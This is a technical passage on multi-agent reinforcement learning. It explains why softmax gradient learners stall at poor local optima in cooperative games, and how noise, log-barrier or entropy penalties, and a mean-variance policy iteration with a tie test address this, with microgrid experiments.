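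The coordination game is not of this kind, because it has a strict local optimum at $(0,0)$. Gradient flow from any start $(p,p)$ with $0<p<1/3$ ends there, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) also proves. Larger steps do not help, because they only follow the average gradient further into the corner. The perturbation rule would not even trigger if the agents tested the raw gradient, which has length 1.41 at $(0,0)$. They would have to test how far the projected update moves them.

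The line $x+y=2/3$ is 0.47 away from the worse corner, $(0,0)$, and 0.94 away from the better one, $(1,1)$, so random pushes with a radius between these values can move the pair out of the worse corner but never out of the better one. The theorems use far smaller pushes, with a radius below $\epsilon/400$ in the version that Jin and colleagues prove in detail. The useful range also depends on payoffs that the agents do not know in advance. If the penalty for a mismatch is 10 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.74.

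## Penalties that keep probabilities away from zero

Noise in the scores hardly changes a nearly deterministic softmax policy, so learners need another way out of the flat corners of the softmax parameterisation. A penalty on small probabilities adds a push that stays strong as a probability shrinks. A small penalty weight gets learners out of these corners, while a large one also removes inferior local optima but shifts the best optimum.

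### False stopping points under softmax

For softmax policies, the slope of agent $i$'s objective with respect to its score for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{d_\theta(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\overline A_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ is the action's probability, and the *averaged advantage* $\overline A_i(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour in that state, given the other agents' current policies. The slope is zero when the advantage is zero, as at a fully mixed equilibrium, or when the probability is zero, as at a mismatched corner.

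Zhang, Mei and colleagues tell the two cases apart with a number $c(\theta)$. For each agent and state, add up the probabilities of the actions that are currently best against the partners; $c(\theta)$ is the smallest of these sums. They prove that

$$\text{gain available to agent } i \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal A_i|}\;M(\theta)}{c(\theta)}\,\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta)\big\|,$$

where $M(\theta)$ is the largest value of $1/d_\theta(s)$ over the states. A short gradient therefore certifies a near-equilibrium only if $c(\theta)$ is not small. At a stationary point, $c$ is 1 if the point is an equilibrium and 0 if it is not, with nothing in between. At the mismatched joint policy $(0.99, 0.01)$ of the coordination game, $c=0.01$. The second agent's gradient has length 0.028, but the bound still allows a gain of 3.9, and the true gain is 1.95.

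Unpenalised learners eventually leave such corners, but this can take a long time. Zhang, Mei and colleagues prove that softmax gradient play converges to an equilibrium if the stationary policies are isolated from one another. The odd-number game, with its lines of equilibria, doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the pair starts at $x=1-\varepsilon$, $y=\varepsilon$. Action 1 is better for the second agent by almost 2, but $y$ grows by only about $4y^2$ per update of step size 1. It therefore takes about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ updates for $y$ to become sizeable, or 250,000 updates when $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

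### Why partners make it worse

When an agent learns alone in a game without states, the value of each action is fixed. An action that loses its probability because it is worse than the others stays worse, so dropping it does no harm. With partners, an action's average value changes as the partners' policies change, so an action can lose nearly all its probability and then become the best one.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues built a small game to show this. Both agents receive the reward in the table.

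| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | 0.2 | −1 |

They ran ordinary gradient play and *natural gradient play*, which rescales each agent's gradient by the inverse of its Fisher information matrix. Under softmax, the rescaling cancels the factor $\pi_i$ in the slope, and the update becomes multiplicative:

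$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \;\leftarrow\; \text{const}\cdot\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,\overline A_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

This rule leaves a mismatched corner quickly, in a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. It still got stuck from about iteration 100 to iteration 400 in the experiment, which started from uniform policies with step size 5.

Against a partner who chooses at random, agent 1's action 2 earns 0.155 on average and action 3 earns −0.4, so action 3 starts losing probability at once. Agent 2 drifts toward action 1, but slowly, because it gains only 0.01 by doing so. Action 3 becomes agent 1's best choice once agent 2 plays action 1 more than 96.6% of the time, which takes about 70 updates. By then action 3 is around $10^{28}$ times less likely than action 2. Its advantage is at most 0.04, so each update multiplies its probability relative to action 2 by at most 1.22,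 and it needs roughly 350 more updates to recover. This cannot happen in single-agent problems with fixed values, which is why natural gradient has much better bounds there.

Even a single agent can face long delays when there are several states. Zhang, Mei and colleagues cite a result that $c$ can be exponentially small in the number of states, even from a uniform start.

### The log-barrier penalty

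The remedy that they analyse adds the logarithm of every action probability to the objective:

$$\widetilde J_i(\theta) = J_i(\theta) + w\sum_{s,a}\log \pi_i(a\mid s).$$

The sum goes to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, hence the name *log-barrier*. Each agent can compute the term from its own policy. (Weighting the states by how often the team visits them would break this, because the visits depend on everyone.) The slope of the penalised objective is

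$$\frac{d_\theta(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\overline A_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma} \;+\; w\,\big(1-|\mathcal A_i|\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\big).$$

The penalty term pushes every action's probability toward $1/|\mathcal A_i|$. For a very unlikely action, the push is almost exactly $w$, no matter how small the action's probability is. In the coordination game with $w=0.01$, the pair that started $10^{-6}$ from the mismatched corner escapes in roughly 430 updates instead of 250,000.

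The formula also shows how much the penalty can cost. Suppose that no penalised slope exceeds $w$. Subtract $w$ from both sides and divide by $\pi_i(a\mid s)$, and the probability cancels:

$$\frac{\overline A_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{w\,|\mathcal A_i|}{d_\theta(s)} \;\le\; w\,M\,A,$$

with $M$ the largest $1/d_\theta(s)$ over all policies and states and $A$ the largest number of actions. The left side bounds what an agent can gain alone, so the team is within $wMA$ of an equilibrium. The troublesome $c$ no longer appears.

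The number of updates follows from the same threshold. While some slope exceeds $w$, each update of size $\eta$ raises the penalised objective by at least about $\eta w^2/2$. If the agents start from uniform policies, the penalty term is already at its maximum, so the total rise cannot exceed the range of the unpenalised objective. With the step size that the proof allows, this gives

$$\text{gap}\;\le\; wMA, \qquad \text{updates} \;\approx\; \text{const}\cdot\frac{n\,\Delta\phi}{(1-\gamma)^4\,w^2},$$

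where $n$ is the number of agents and $\Delta\phi$ is the range of the potential per step (for a shared objective, the range of the reward). Halving $w$ halves the bias and quadruples the time. To reach a gap of $\epsilon$, the agents set $w=\epsilon/(MA)$, which gives the bounds on the right of the next table.

| Updates to reach a gap of $\epsilon$ (up to constants) | No penalty | Log-barrier |
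|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | $\dfrac{n A\,\Delta\phi\,M^2}{(1-\gamma)^4 c^2\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{n A^2\,\Delta\phi\,M^2}{(1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2}$ |
| Natural gradient play | $\dfrac{n\,\Delta\phi^2 M}{(1-\gamma)^3 c\,\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{n A\,\Delta\phi\,M^2}{(1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2}$ |

In the left column, $c$ is the smallest value of $c(\theta)$ along the run, which nobody knows in advance and which can be arbitrarily small. Removing it adds a factor of $A$, and for natural gradient play also a factor of $M$. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) has a similar result, that the joint policy is near an equilibrium if the penalised gradient has a small enough norm.

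The experiments agree with the bounds. In the three-by-two game, the penalised versions (with $w=0.003$) converged faster but kept a small gap, which the unpenalised ones would eventually close. All four methods did well when started near a stable equilibrium, but the penalised ones escaped much faster when started near a stationary point that was not an equilibrium. Games with three and eight agents gave similar results. A practical weakness of penalised natural gradient play is that its exponent contains $1/\pi_i(a\mid s)$, which can be enormous, so Zhang, Mei and colleagues had to cap each change at 1. With the small steps of the theorem, the penalty itself keeps this term from growing too large by holding all probabilities above a floor, roughly 0.0006 for this game and weight.

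All these guarantees concern equilibria, and $(0,0)$ in the coordination game is an equilibrium. A gap of 0.01 there means $w=0.005$, which moves the worse optimum to about $(0.005, 0.005)$ but doesn't remove it, since that takes a much larger weight.

### The coordination game with a penalty

With the log-barrier, the two agents climb

$$3xy - x - y + w\,\big[\ln x + \ln(1-x) + \ln y + \ln(1-y)\big].$$

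The first agent's slope is zero when $3y-1 = w\,(2x-1)/\big(x(1-x)\big)$, and the second agent's condition is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The right side increases with $x$. If $x$ were smaller than $y$, the two conditions together would require $y$ to be smaller than $x$, so every stationary point has $x=y=p$. Solving for the weight gives

$$w = \frac{p(1-p)(1-3p)}{1-2p}.$$

Between $p=0$ and $p=1/3$, this expression rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.107 at $p\approx0.194$, then falls back to zero. For any positive $w$ below that maximum, it equals $w$ at two points in this interval, the worse optimum and the saddle. These points move closer together as $w$ grows, then merge and disappear at about $w=0.107$. Only the better optimum remains, and the penalty has moved it too.

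| Weight $w$ | Worse optimum | Better optimum | $J$ at the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.949 | 0.80 |
| 0.107 | none | 0.945 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | none | 0.895 | 0.61 |

For small weights the loss is about $2w$. Learning is also slow when the weight is just above the threshold, because the slope is tiny near where the optimum vanished. With a step size of 0.01 on the probabilities, a pair starting at $(0.1,0.1)$ needs about 730 updates to reach $(0.8,0.8)$ at $w=0.11$, but only about 150 at $w=0.2$.

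Entropy is the more common penalty in practice. The *entropy* of a policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, is largest when all actions are equally likely. Adding each agent's entropy with weight $\iota$ removes the worse optimum at $\iota\approx0.32$. The better optimum is then at 0.998, where $J\approx0.99$, a far smaller loss than the log-barrier's 0.21. Near the corner, the log-barrier's slope grows like $1/(1-p)$ and the entropy's only like $\ln(1/(1-p))$, so entropy disturbs a good deterministic policy much less.

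Because its penalty is mild, entropy is also a poor way to escape flat corners under ordinary softmax gradients. Its push on the score of an action with probability $\varepsilon$ is about $\iota\,\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which shrinks almost as fast as the reward's slope. Starting $10^{-6}$ from the mismatched corner, escape takes 250,000 updates without a penalty, about 80,000 with an entropy weight of 0.32, and 430 with a log-barrier weight of 0.01. Zhang, Mei and colleagues could not prove equally strong bounds for entropy, but they stress that their result does not mean the log-barrier is better in practice.

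### Lowering the weight

One approach is to start with a weight large enough that only one optimum remains, then reduce it. This works in the coordination game. With the pair at 0.945, the worse optimum reappears on the far side of the saddle when $w$ falls below 0.107. As $w$ goes to zero, the pair follows the better optimum to $(1,1)$.

Lowering the weight becomes essential when the penalty for a mismatch is large. With a mismatch penalty of 10, the log-barrier needs a weight of about 2.0 to remove the worse optimum, and the remaining optimum is at 0.77, where $J\approx-2.9$. With entropy, $J$ is about −1.5 at the corresponding point. Both values are below the 0 that the agents would get at the worse corner, so fixed weights of this size would leave the team worse off than using neither term.

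The simplest way to fail is to lower the penalty too early. In the run at $w=0.11$, the pair crosses $1/3$ only after about 640 updates. If the agents drop the penalty before then, they return to $(0,0)$.

Lowering the penalty weight slowly can still lead agents to a poor joint policy. Suppose three agents share a reward of 1 if all choose action 1, 0 if none does, −0.5 if exactly one does and −2 if exactly two do. Against partners who choose at random, action 1 earns −0.875 and action 0 earns −0.75, so under a heavy penalty the single optimum has every agent choosing action 1 slightly less than half the time. As the weight falls, this probability stays below one half and eventually reaches zero, where $J=0$ instead of 1. In the coordination game, action 1 earns 0 against a random partner and action 0 earns −0.5, so the same procedure leads to the better joint policy.

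Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse this effect for a smooth version of Q-learning, a method that learns action values and turns them into probabilities. In potential games, their learners climb the potential plus a weighted entropy term for each agent. They prove that, for any factor, there are potential games in which a temporary phase of heavy exploration multiplies the agents' final rewards by at least that factor, and others in which it divides them by as much. Their example of a loss is the Stag Hunt. Both agents earn 3 if they choose action 1 and 1.5 if they choose action 2; if they differ, the one on action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 2. Agents that begin near the better equilibrium, raise the entropy weight and lower it again end up at the worse one for good. It is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the one whose action does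 better against a partner choosing at random. (The rewards differ between agents here, and the potential itself is highest at the equilibrium that pays 1.5.)

Leonardos and Piliouras also show that, when agents' interests are aligned, enough exploration by one agent can change what both agents play. If only the first agent in the coordination game has a log-barrier penalty, and the penalty's weight exceeds $2/3$, that agent plays action 1 more than a third of the time even against a partner that never does, so the partner switches to action 1. This threshold is about six times the weight that suffices when both agents have the penalty. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) defines the critical weight of one agent as a function of the other's and notes that it generally has no closed form, so in practice agents have to find it by trial.

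Leonardos and Piliouras also ran one cycle of rising and falling exploration in a game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs. Before the cycle, learners from 100 different starts were at different local optima. Afterwards they were all at the global optimum. This outcome is not guaranteed, as the three-agent game above shows.

### Entropy in networked average-reward learning

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use entropy to prove convergence to a global optimum when agents have only local information. The agents are nodes in a network, and each sees its own local state. An agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' states, and the team maximises the long-run average of the summed rewards. To judge actions, an agent uses estimates from agents at most $k$ links away. The method relies on influence shrinking by a factor $\rho<1$ with each link.

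Besides their one-step version of the coordination game, they construct one with moving states in which softmax gradient ascent provably ends at the worse corner. Each of two agents moves between states A, B and C:

- In A, action $b$ earns 1 and almost always keeps the agent in A. Action $a$ earns nothing and takes it to B with probability 0.99.
- In B the agent earns nothing. If the other agent is there too, it moves to C with probability 0.9. Otherwise it stays with probability 0.9 and returns to A with probability 0.1.
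- In C it earns 10 and usually returns to A.

If both agents always choose $a$ in state A, the team earns 6.18 per step on average. If both always choose $b$, it earns 1.87. When both almost always choose $b$, an agent that tries $a$ usually waits alone in B for about ten steps. The expected loss from waiting is proportional to the agent's own probability of $a$, whereas the chance of meeting its partner in B depends on the product of both agents' probabilities. The slope at the policy where both always choose $b$ is −4.69 for each agent. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that if both start with a small enough probability of $a$, softmax gradient ascent in continuous time drives both probabilities to zero. Without a penalty, the guarantee for their learning algorithm therefore covers only the length of the gradient.

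The remedy is to maximise

$$J(\theta) + \iota\sum_i\sum_{s_i}\omega_i(s_i)\,H\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_i)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the weights $\omega_i$ on the states are fixed in advance. Each agent can then compute the gradient of its own entropy term exactly. Let $\omega_{\min}$ be the smallest state weight and $\overline L_J$ a bound on the upward curvature of $J$. If $\iota\,\omega_{\min}>\overline L_J$, the downward curvature of the entropy outweighs the upward curvature of $J$ everywhere, and the sum has a single optimum. Under the further assumption that all action probabilities stay above some $\delta$ during learning, the expected distance from the optimal penalised value after $T$ steps is at most of order

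$$e^{-\mu A_T}\,\cdot\,\text{initial distance} \;+\; \frac{1}{\mu}\Big[\frac{\log T}{\sqrt T} + \varepsilon^2 + \rho^{2(k+1)}\Big], \qquad \mu=\delta^2\,(\iota\,\omega_{\min}-\overline L_J).$$

Here $A_T$ is the sum of the step sizes, $\varepsilon$ is the error from approximating action values with a limited number of features, and the last term is the cost of ignoring agents more than $k$ links away. A heavier penalty makes $\mu$ larger and learning faster. The loss in actual reward can then be as large as

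$$J^\star - J \;\le\; \text{penalised distance} + \iota\sum_i\ln|\mathcal A_i|.$$

The theorem covers the final policy as well as the best one along the way, but the global optimum it concerns is that of the penalised objective. The penalty weight it requires can be so large that this optimum is nearly useless. For the coordination game, the paper's general formula for $\overline L_J$ gives a weight of about 80, although 0.32 is enough to remove the worse optimum and 0.75 makes the objective concave. At $\iota=80$ the optimum is at $x=y\approx0.502$, where $J\approx-0.25$, which is lower than at the worse corner.

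The penalty does even more harm in Zhang, Shi and colleagues' hidden-state game, where going left half the time earns the lowest reward and has the highest entropy. Any penalty weight that makes the objective concave also makes this policy its optimum, so the agent converges to it. They call the penalty "a remedy rather than a universal fix".

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) study cooperative games in which each agent observes only part of the situation. They prove that every such game has a finite entropy weight above which the exact softmax gradient flow ends at the same joint policy from any start. Much smaller weights can work in practice. An earlier version extended the theorem to sampled gradients with finite steps, but they found an error in that part of the proof and now state it as a conjecture.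 The theorem requires an entropy term that rewards randomness only in the current decision. If the term also rewards reaching situations where agents can be random later, several optima can remain at any weight.

Rounding the policy after training, so that each agent always takes its most probable action, can recover the lost reward without lowering the weight. In the coordination game, this raises the reward from 0.945 to 1. Even with a mismatch penalty of 10, it raises $J$ from −2.9 to 1.

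One study tested the effect of the entropy weight in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must agree on what hints mean. It trained several teams separately and then mixed their members. With an entropy weight of 0.01, two-player teams scored 24.51 out of 25 with their own partners but only 15.45 with partners from another run. With a weight of 0.05, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45. In the five-player game, a weight of 0.08 raised the mixed score from 0.32 to 21.27, or to 23.59 with a different network design. The runs had evidently stopped settling on different conventions, although high entropy does not show whether the shared convention is the best one.

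The rounding step has the same weakness as lowering the weight. At a stationary point of the penalised game, the most probable action is the best response to partners who still act partly at random, and it may not be the best response once they stop doing so. Forkel and colleagues give an example with two players. One sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and the other guesses which it is, for a reward of 10 if right and −10 if wrong. The first player can either show the pet, which subtracts 8 from the reward and leaves 2 if the second player guesses correctly, or end the game for a reward of 1. At any weight high enough to make all runs agree, the first player ends the game, because a partly random partner might guess wrong even after seeing the pet. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the runs agreed only when the weight was so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

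## Updating agents in turn and testing for ties

*Policy iteration* uses no gradient, unlike the methods that add noise or penalties. An agent computes the value of every action under the current joint policy, then switches in each state to the action with the highest value. Because it moves directly from one deterministic policy to another, it isn't slowed by softmax gradients, which are close to zero near deterministic policies. It can still stop at a tie, where another action has the same value as the current one.

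With ordinary rewards, an agent gains nothing by switching alone between tied actions. This changes when a team also cares about how much its reward fluctuates. Junkai Hu and Li Xia study such teams in *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games*, and they add a test that finds the ties worth breaking. Their shared objective is

$$J(\theta) = R(\theta) - b\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

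Here $R(\theta)$ is the average reward per step over an endless run, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is the variance of the per-step reward, and $b\ge 0$ sets how heavily the team's objective penalises this variance. Hu and Xia assume that the system keeps returning to every state under every joint policy, so long-run averages do not depend on the starting state.

### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming finds the best action in a state by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. This requires the reward of an action to be a fixed number. With a variance term, the reward is not fixed, because the penalty on it depends on its distance from the average, which depends on what the agents do in every other state and at every later time.

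For example, suppose a single agent is equally likely to be in either of two states at every step, whatever it does. In each state it can take a reward of 0 or 3, and $b=1$. If it takes 3 in both states, $J=3$. If it takes 0 in both, $J=0$. If it takes 3 in one and 0 in the other, the mean is 1.5 and the variance 2.25, so $J=-0.75$. The best action in the first state is therefore 3 if the agent takes 3 in the second, and 0 if it takes 0 there. Without the variance term, 3 would be best in each state regardless of the other. The agent has to coordinate its choices across states, much as the two agents in the coordination game have to coordinate with each other.

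A second difficulty comes from having several agents, and it appears even at $b=0$. If the agents in the coordination game start at $(1,0)$ and each switches at the same time to the best reply to the other's current action, they alternate between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ forever, with $J=-1$ throughout.

### The performance difference formula

Hu and Xia handle the variance by measuring it from a fixed level. Choose any number $q$ and give the team the reward

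$$f_q(s,a) = r(s,a) - b\,\big(r(s,a)-q\big)^2,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the original reward for joint action $a$ in state $s$. This reward no longer depends on the policy, so the standard theory applies to it. The average squared distance from $q$ is the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and $q$, so the long-run average of $f_q$ is

$$J_q(\theta) = J(\theta) - b\,\big(R(\theta)-q\big)^2.$$

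Measuring the variance around any value other than the mean overstates it, so $J_q$ never exceeds $J$. The two are equal when $q$ is the policy's own mean.

The next step compares two joint policies, the current one $\theta$ and a new one $\theta'$. Let $V(s)$ be the total amount by which the rewards $f_q$ collected from state $s$ onward exceed their long-run average under $\theta$. The *advantage* of joint action $a$ is

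$$A(s,a) = f_q(s,a) - J_q(\theta) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s),$$

with $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. Now average $A$ over the states and actions that occur in the long run under the *new* policy. The current state and the next state then have the same distribution, so the two $V$ terms cancel. What remains is $J_q(\theta')-J_q(\theta)$.

Finally, set $q$ to the old mean $R(\theta)$. Then $J_q(\theta)=J(\theta)$, while $J_q(\theta')$ falls short of $J(\theta')$ by $b\,(R(\theta')-R(\theta))^2$. Moving that term across gives the performance difference formula:

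$$J(\theta')-J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb E_{\theta'}\big[A(s,a)\big] \;+\; b\,\big(R(\theta')-R(\theta)\big)^2.$$

The expectation is the long-run average under $\theta'$. The last term is never negative, so a change whose advantages are non-negative in every state cannot lower $J$, even though the agents computed those advantages using the mean from before the change.

The extra term is also why gradients miss some improvements. If an agent adopts a new policy only with a small probability $\delta$, the change in the mean is proportional to $\delta$, and the square of that change is proportional to $\delta^2$. To first order, only the average advantage affects $J$.

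### Updating one agent at a time

The agents need to search only deterministic policies. Hu and Xia note that a single controller choosing all actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, and a deterministic rule for the joint action splits into one deterministic rule per agent. So some deterministic joint policy maximises $J$ and is a Nash equilibrium. *Team Variance Optimization of n-Player Stochastic Games with Separately Controlled Chains* (2025) proves the corresponding result for teams that minimise only variance.

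The algorithm starts from any deterministic joint policy and works in rounds:

1. Draw a random order of the agents.
2. For the current joint policy, compute the mean reward, the adjusted rewards $f$ with $q$ equal to that mean, the values $V$ (by solving one linear equation per state) and the advantages.
3. Let the next agent choose, in every state, the action with the highest advantage averaged over the other agents' current policies. If its present action is among the best, it keeps it.
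4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining agent, always starting from the joint policy that the earlier agents have already revised.
5. Stop if nobody changed during the round. Otherwise begin a new round.

The updates never lower $J$. An agent's current action always has an average advantage of zero, because its policy is deterministic and the advantages of the current joint policy average to zero in each state. The best action therefore has an average advantage of at least zero, so both terms of the difference formula are non-negative. If the agent changes its action in some state, the average advantage there is strictly positive, and because the team keeps visiting that state, $J$ rises strictly. The algorithm can then never return to an earlier joint policy, and since there are only finitely many deterministic ones, it must stop. When it does, no action of any agent has a positive average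 advantage in any state, so the end point is a first-order stationary point.

Hu and Xia give no bound on the number of rounds. Each round takes one full evaluation per agent.

In the coordination game with $b=0$, a team that starts at $(1,0)$ ends at $(0,0)$ if agent 1 moves first and at $(1,1)$ if agent 2 does. A team at $(0,0)$ stays there. A positive $b$ makes things worse by penalising the better switch from $(1,0)$ more heavily, although no deterministic joint policy has any variance in this game. The mean at $(1,0)$ is $-1$. If agent 1 switches to action 0, the reward rises by 1 and the advantage is $1-b$. If agent 2 switches to action 1, the reward rises by 2 and the advantage is $2-4b$.

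| Variance weight | Where the plain algorithm goes from $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| $b<1/2$ | $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, depending on who moves first |
| $1/2\le b<1$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $b\ge1$ | stays at $(1,0)$, where $J=-1$ |

The larger improvement becomes undetectable first. When an agent occasionally tries a much better action, the reward jumps between two distant values, and near the old policy this added variance outweighs the higher mean.

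### The tie test

At $b=1$ agent 1's switch in this game has an advantage of exactly zero, although it would raise $J$ by 1. Ties of this kind are what the modified algorithm looks for. After the plain algorithm stops, it does the following:

- For each agent, list every other deterministic policy that takes a highest-advantage action in every state.
- Compute the mean reward that each listed policy would give with the other agents' policies unchanged.
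- If one of these means differs from the current mean, switch that agent to that policy and run the plain algorithm again from there.
- If every listed policy of every agent has the current mean, stop.

A tied policy has an advantage of zero in every state, so the first term of the difference formula is zero, however much the switch changes the states that the team visits. The gain from the switch is therefore exactly $b$ times the squared change in the mean, which is positive whether the mean goes up or down.

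An example in which the mean reward falls needs two states. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either state at each step. It earns 0 in one state and can choose a reward of 1 or 2 in the other, with $b=1$. If it takes 2, the mean is 1 and the variance is 1, so $J=0$. The adjusted rewards are then tied, at $2-(2-1)^2=1$ for taking 2 and $1-(1-1)^2=1$ for taking 1. Switching to 1 halves the mean to 0.5 but cuts the variance to 0.25, so $J$ rises by 0.25, the squared change in the mean.

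In an example with one state and two agents, let $b=1$ and let the rewards be $r(0,0)=0$, $r(1,0)=1$, $r(0,1)=-1$ and $r(1,1)=0$, with agent 1's action written first. At $(0,0)$ the mean is 0. The adjusted reward for $(1,0)$ is $1-1^2=0$, so agent 1's two actions tie and it keeps action 0. The adjusted reward for $(0,1)$ is $-1-1^2=-2$, so agent 2 also keeps action 0. The plain algorithm therefore halts with $J=0$. The tie test computes the mean for agent 1's other action, which is 1, and switches agent 1 to that action. The team then reaches $J=1$, the best value in the game.

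| Joint policy | $J$ | Advantage if agent 1 switches | Advantage if agent 2 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | −2 | −2 |

No entry is positive, so the plain algorithm returns its starting joint policy unchanged, even if that is $(0,1)$, the worst one. From $(0,1)$, the tie test moves agent 1, giving $(1,1)$, then agent 2, giving $(1,0)$, with a gain of 1 each time.

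If the agents randomise, playing action 1 with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the objective is $J=x^2+(1-y)^2-1$. It has the same upward curve in $x$ as the earlier single-agent example with a variance term, so noise would also let agent 1 escape. If a random push raises $x$ from 0 to 0.001, gradient steps of size 0.01 then increase $x$ by 2% each, and it reaches 1 after about 350 steps, whereas the tie test needs only one switch.

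### Where the procedure ends

If no ties remain, $J$ has a strictly negative slope along every unilateral change of policy. The slope of $J$ in a joint direction is the sum of the agents' own slopes, so every joint change also lowers $J$ to first order, and the end point is a strict local optimum. Hu and Xia also prove the converse, so strict local equilibria coincide with strict local optima here, as strict equilibria do in potential games.

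The word "local" matters more here than with ordinary rewards, where an agent that cannot gain by a small change cannot gain by a large one either. Suppose agent 1 in the last example could earn $d$ instead of 1 by switching from $(0,0)$, so that the advantage of the switch is $d-d^2$.

| Reward after the switch, $d$ | Advantage | True gain in $J$ | Plain algorithm | With the tie test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
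| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | switches | switches |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | stops | switches |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | stops | stops |

At $d=2$ the joint policy $(0,0)$ is a strict local optimum, even though agent 1 could gain 2 by switching to action 1 on its own. If agent 1 plays action 1 with probability $p$, then $J=4p^2-2p$, which falls to $-1/4$ at $p=1/4$ and rises above zero only after $p=1/2$. The tie test therefore fixes a borderline case, but it does not find the same improvement when the reward is slightly larger.

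A single decision maker can avoid this problem. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2025) splits the problem into two levels, with a standard decision problem inside and a search over the reference level $q$ outside. The split is possible because $J(\theta)$ is the highest value of $J_q(\theta)$ over all $q$. At $d=2$, the inner problem selects action 0 with value 0 when $q=0$, and action 1 with value 2 when $q=2$, so the outer search finds the better policy. The plain algorithm alternates between improving the policy for a fixed $q$ and resetting $q$ to the new mean, and it gets stuck where neither step helps alone. A team could let each agent solve the two-level problem while its partners' policies are fixed. When this procedure stops, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, however large the change. The procedure would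 still not move the coordination game away from $(0,0)$, which is a true equilibrium, and each update would require solving a series of decision problems.

Some ties remain after the test because the tied policies have the same mean. These policies then also have the same $J$, and Hu and Xia treat the ties as harmless. They exclude these joint policies, which cannot lose the best value because they keep the end point. They then state that the end point is a strict local optimum among mixtures of the remaining joint policies.

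For changes by one agent this is right. For joint changes it can fail when two agents have harmless ties at once. Take the coordination game without the mismatch penalty, where the mean reward is $xy$, and let $b=0.5$. At $(0,0)$ each agent is tied and neither can change the mean alone, so the procedure stops and discards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The joint policy $(1,1)$ remains. But if both agents play action 1 with a small probability $t$, then

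$$J = t^2 - 0.5\,t^2(1-t^2) = 0.5\,t^2 + 0.5\,t^4,$$

which is already positive, so $(0,0)$ is not a local optimum among the remaining policies. Removing action 1 from each agent's own list would restore the statement, at the price of excluding the optimum $(1,1)$.

Hu and Xia argue that harmless ties are usually absent because they require two coincidences, an equal advantage and an equal mean. In structured problems, the equal mean may hold automatically. In the microgrids below, for example, most agents cannot influence the mean.

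### What the test costs

Listing tied policies can take exponential time. If an agent has two equally good actions in each of $k$ states, it has $2^k-1$ alternative policies to check, and each check requires computing a long-run average. With ties in 30 states, there are more than a billion alternatives.

The test can avoid this list, though, by computing a second set of advantages for the agent, using the plain reward $r$ with no variance term. By the difference formula with $b=0$, the change in mean reward equals the average of these plain advantages under the new policy. If the plain advantage is zero for every tied action in every state, no tied policy changes the mean, and the test ends. If it is nonzero for some tied action, switching to that action in that one state changes the mean, because the team keeps visiting the state. The whole test then requires solving the same linear equations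 once more and checking each tied action. Switching in only one state may produce a smaller gain, since switching in several states at once could move the mean further.

Exact ties hardly ever occur when values are estimated, so a learner would have to decide how close counts as tied. A switch with a slightly negative advantage is still worthwhile if $b$ times the squared change in the mean exceeds the loss.

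### The microgrid experiments

Hu and Xia tested the plain algorithm on a simplified model of *microgrids*, small local power systems with their own generators and batteries. The reward is the power that the group sells to the main grid in each period (negative when it buys), so the objective favours high and steady sales. Wind power and demand each have six levels, ranging from 0 to 5 MW for wind and from 0.6 to 3.6 MW for demand. Each battery stores up to 5 MWh and charges or discharges at up to 2 MW. The transition probabilities between wind levels are estimated from measured wind speeds.

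Both scenarios have three microgrids with batteries. Only the first microgrid has a wind turbine and may discard power, and in the second scenario it also has local demand. The second scenario has $6^5 = 7{,}776$ states and 250 joint actions. Its table of transition probabilities has about 15 billion entries, and the computation used 130 GB of memory. Adding a microgrid with only a battery would multiply the states by six and the joint actions by five, making the table 180 times larger.

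| | Mean without management | Variance without management | Variance at $b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 (no local demand) | 2.306 | 4.40 | 1.62 |
| Scenario 2 (with local demand) | 0.173 | 5.5 | 2.77 |

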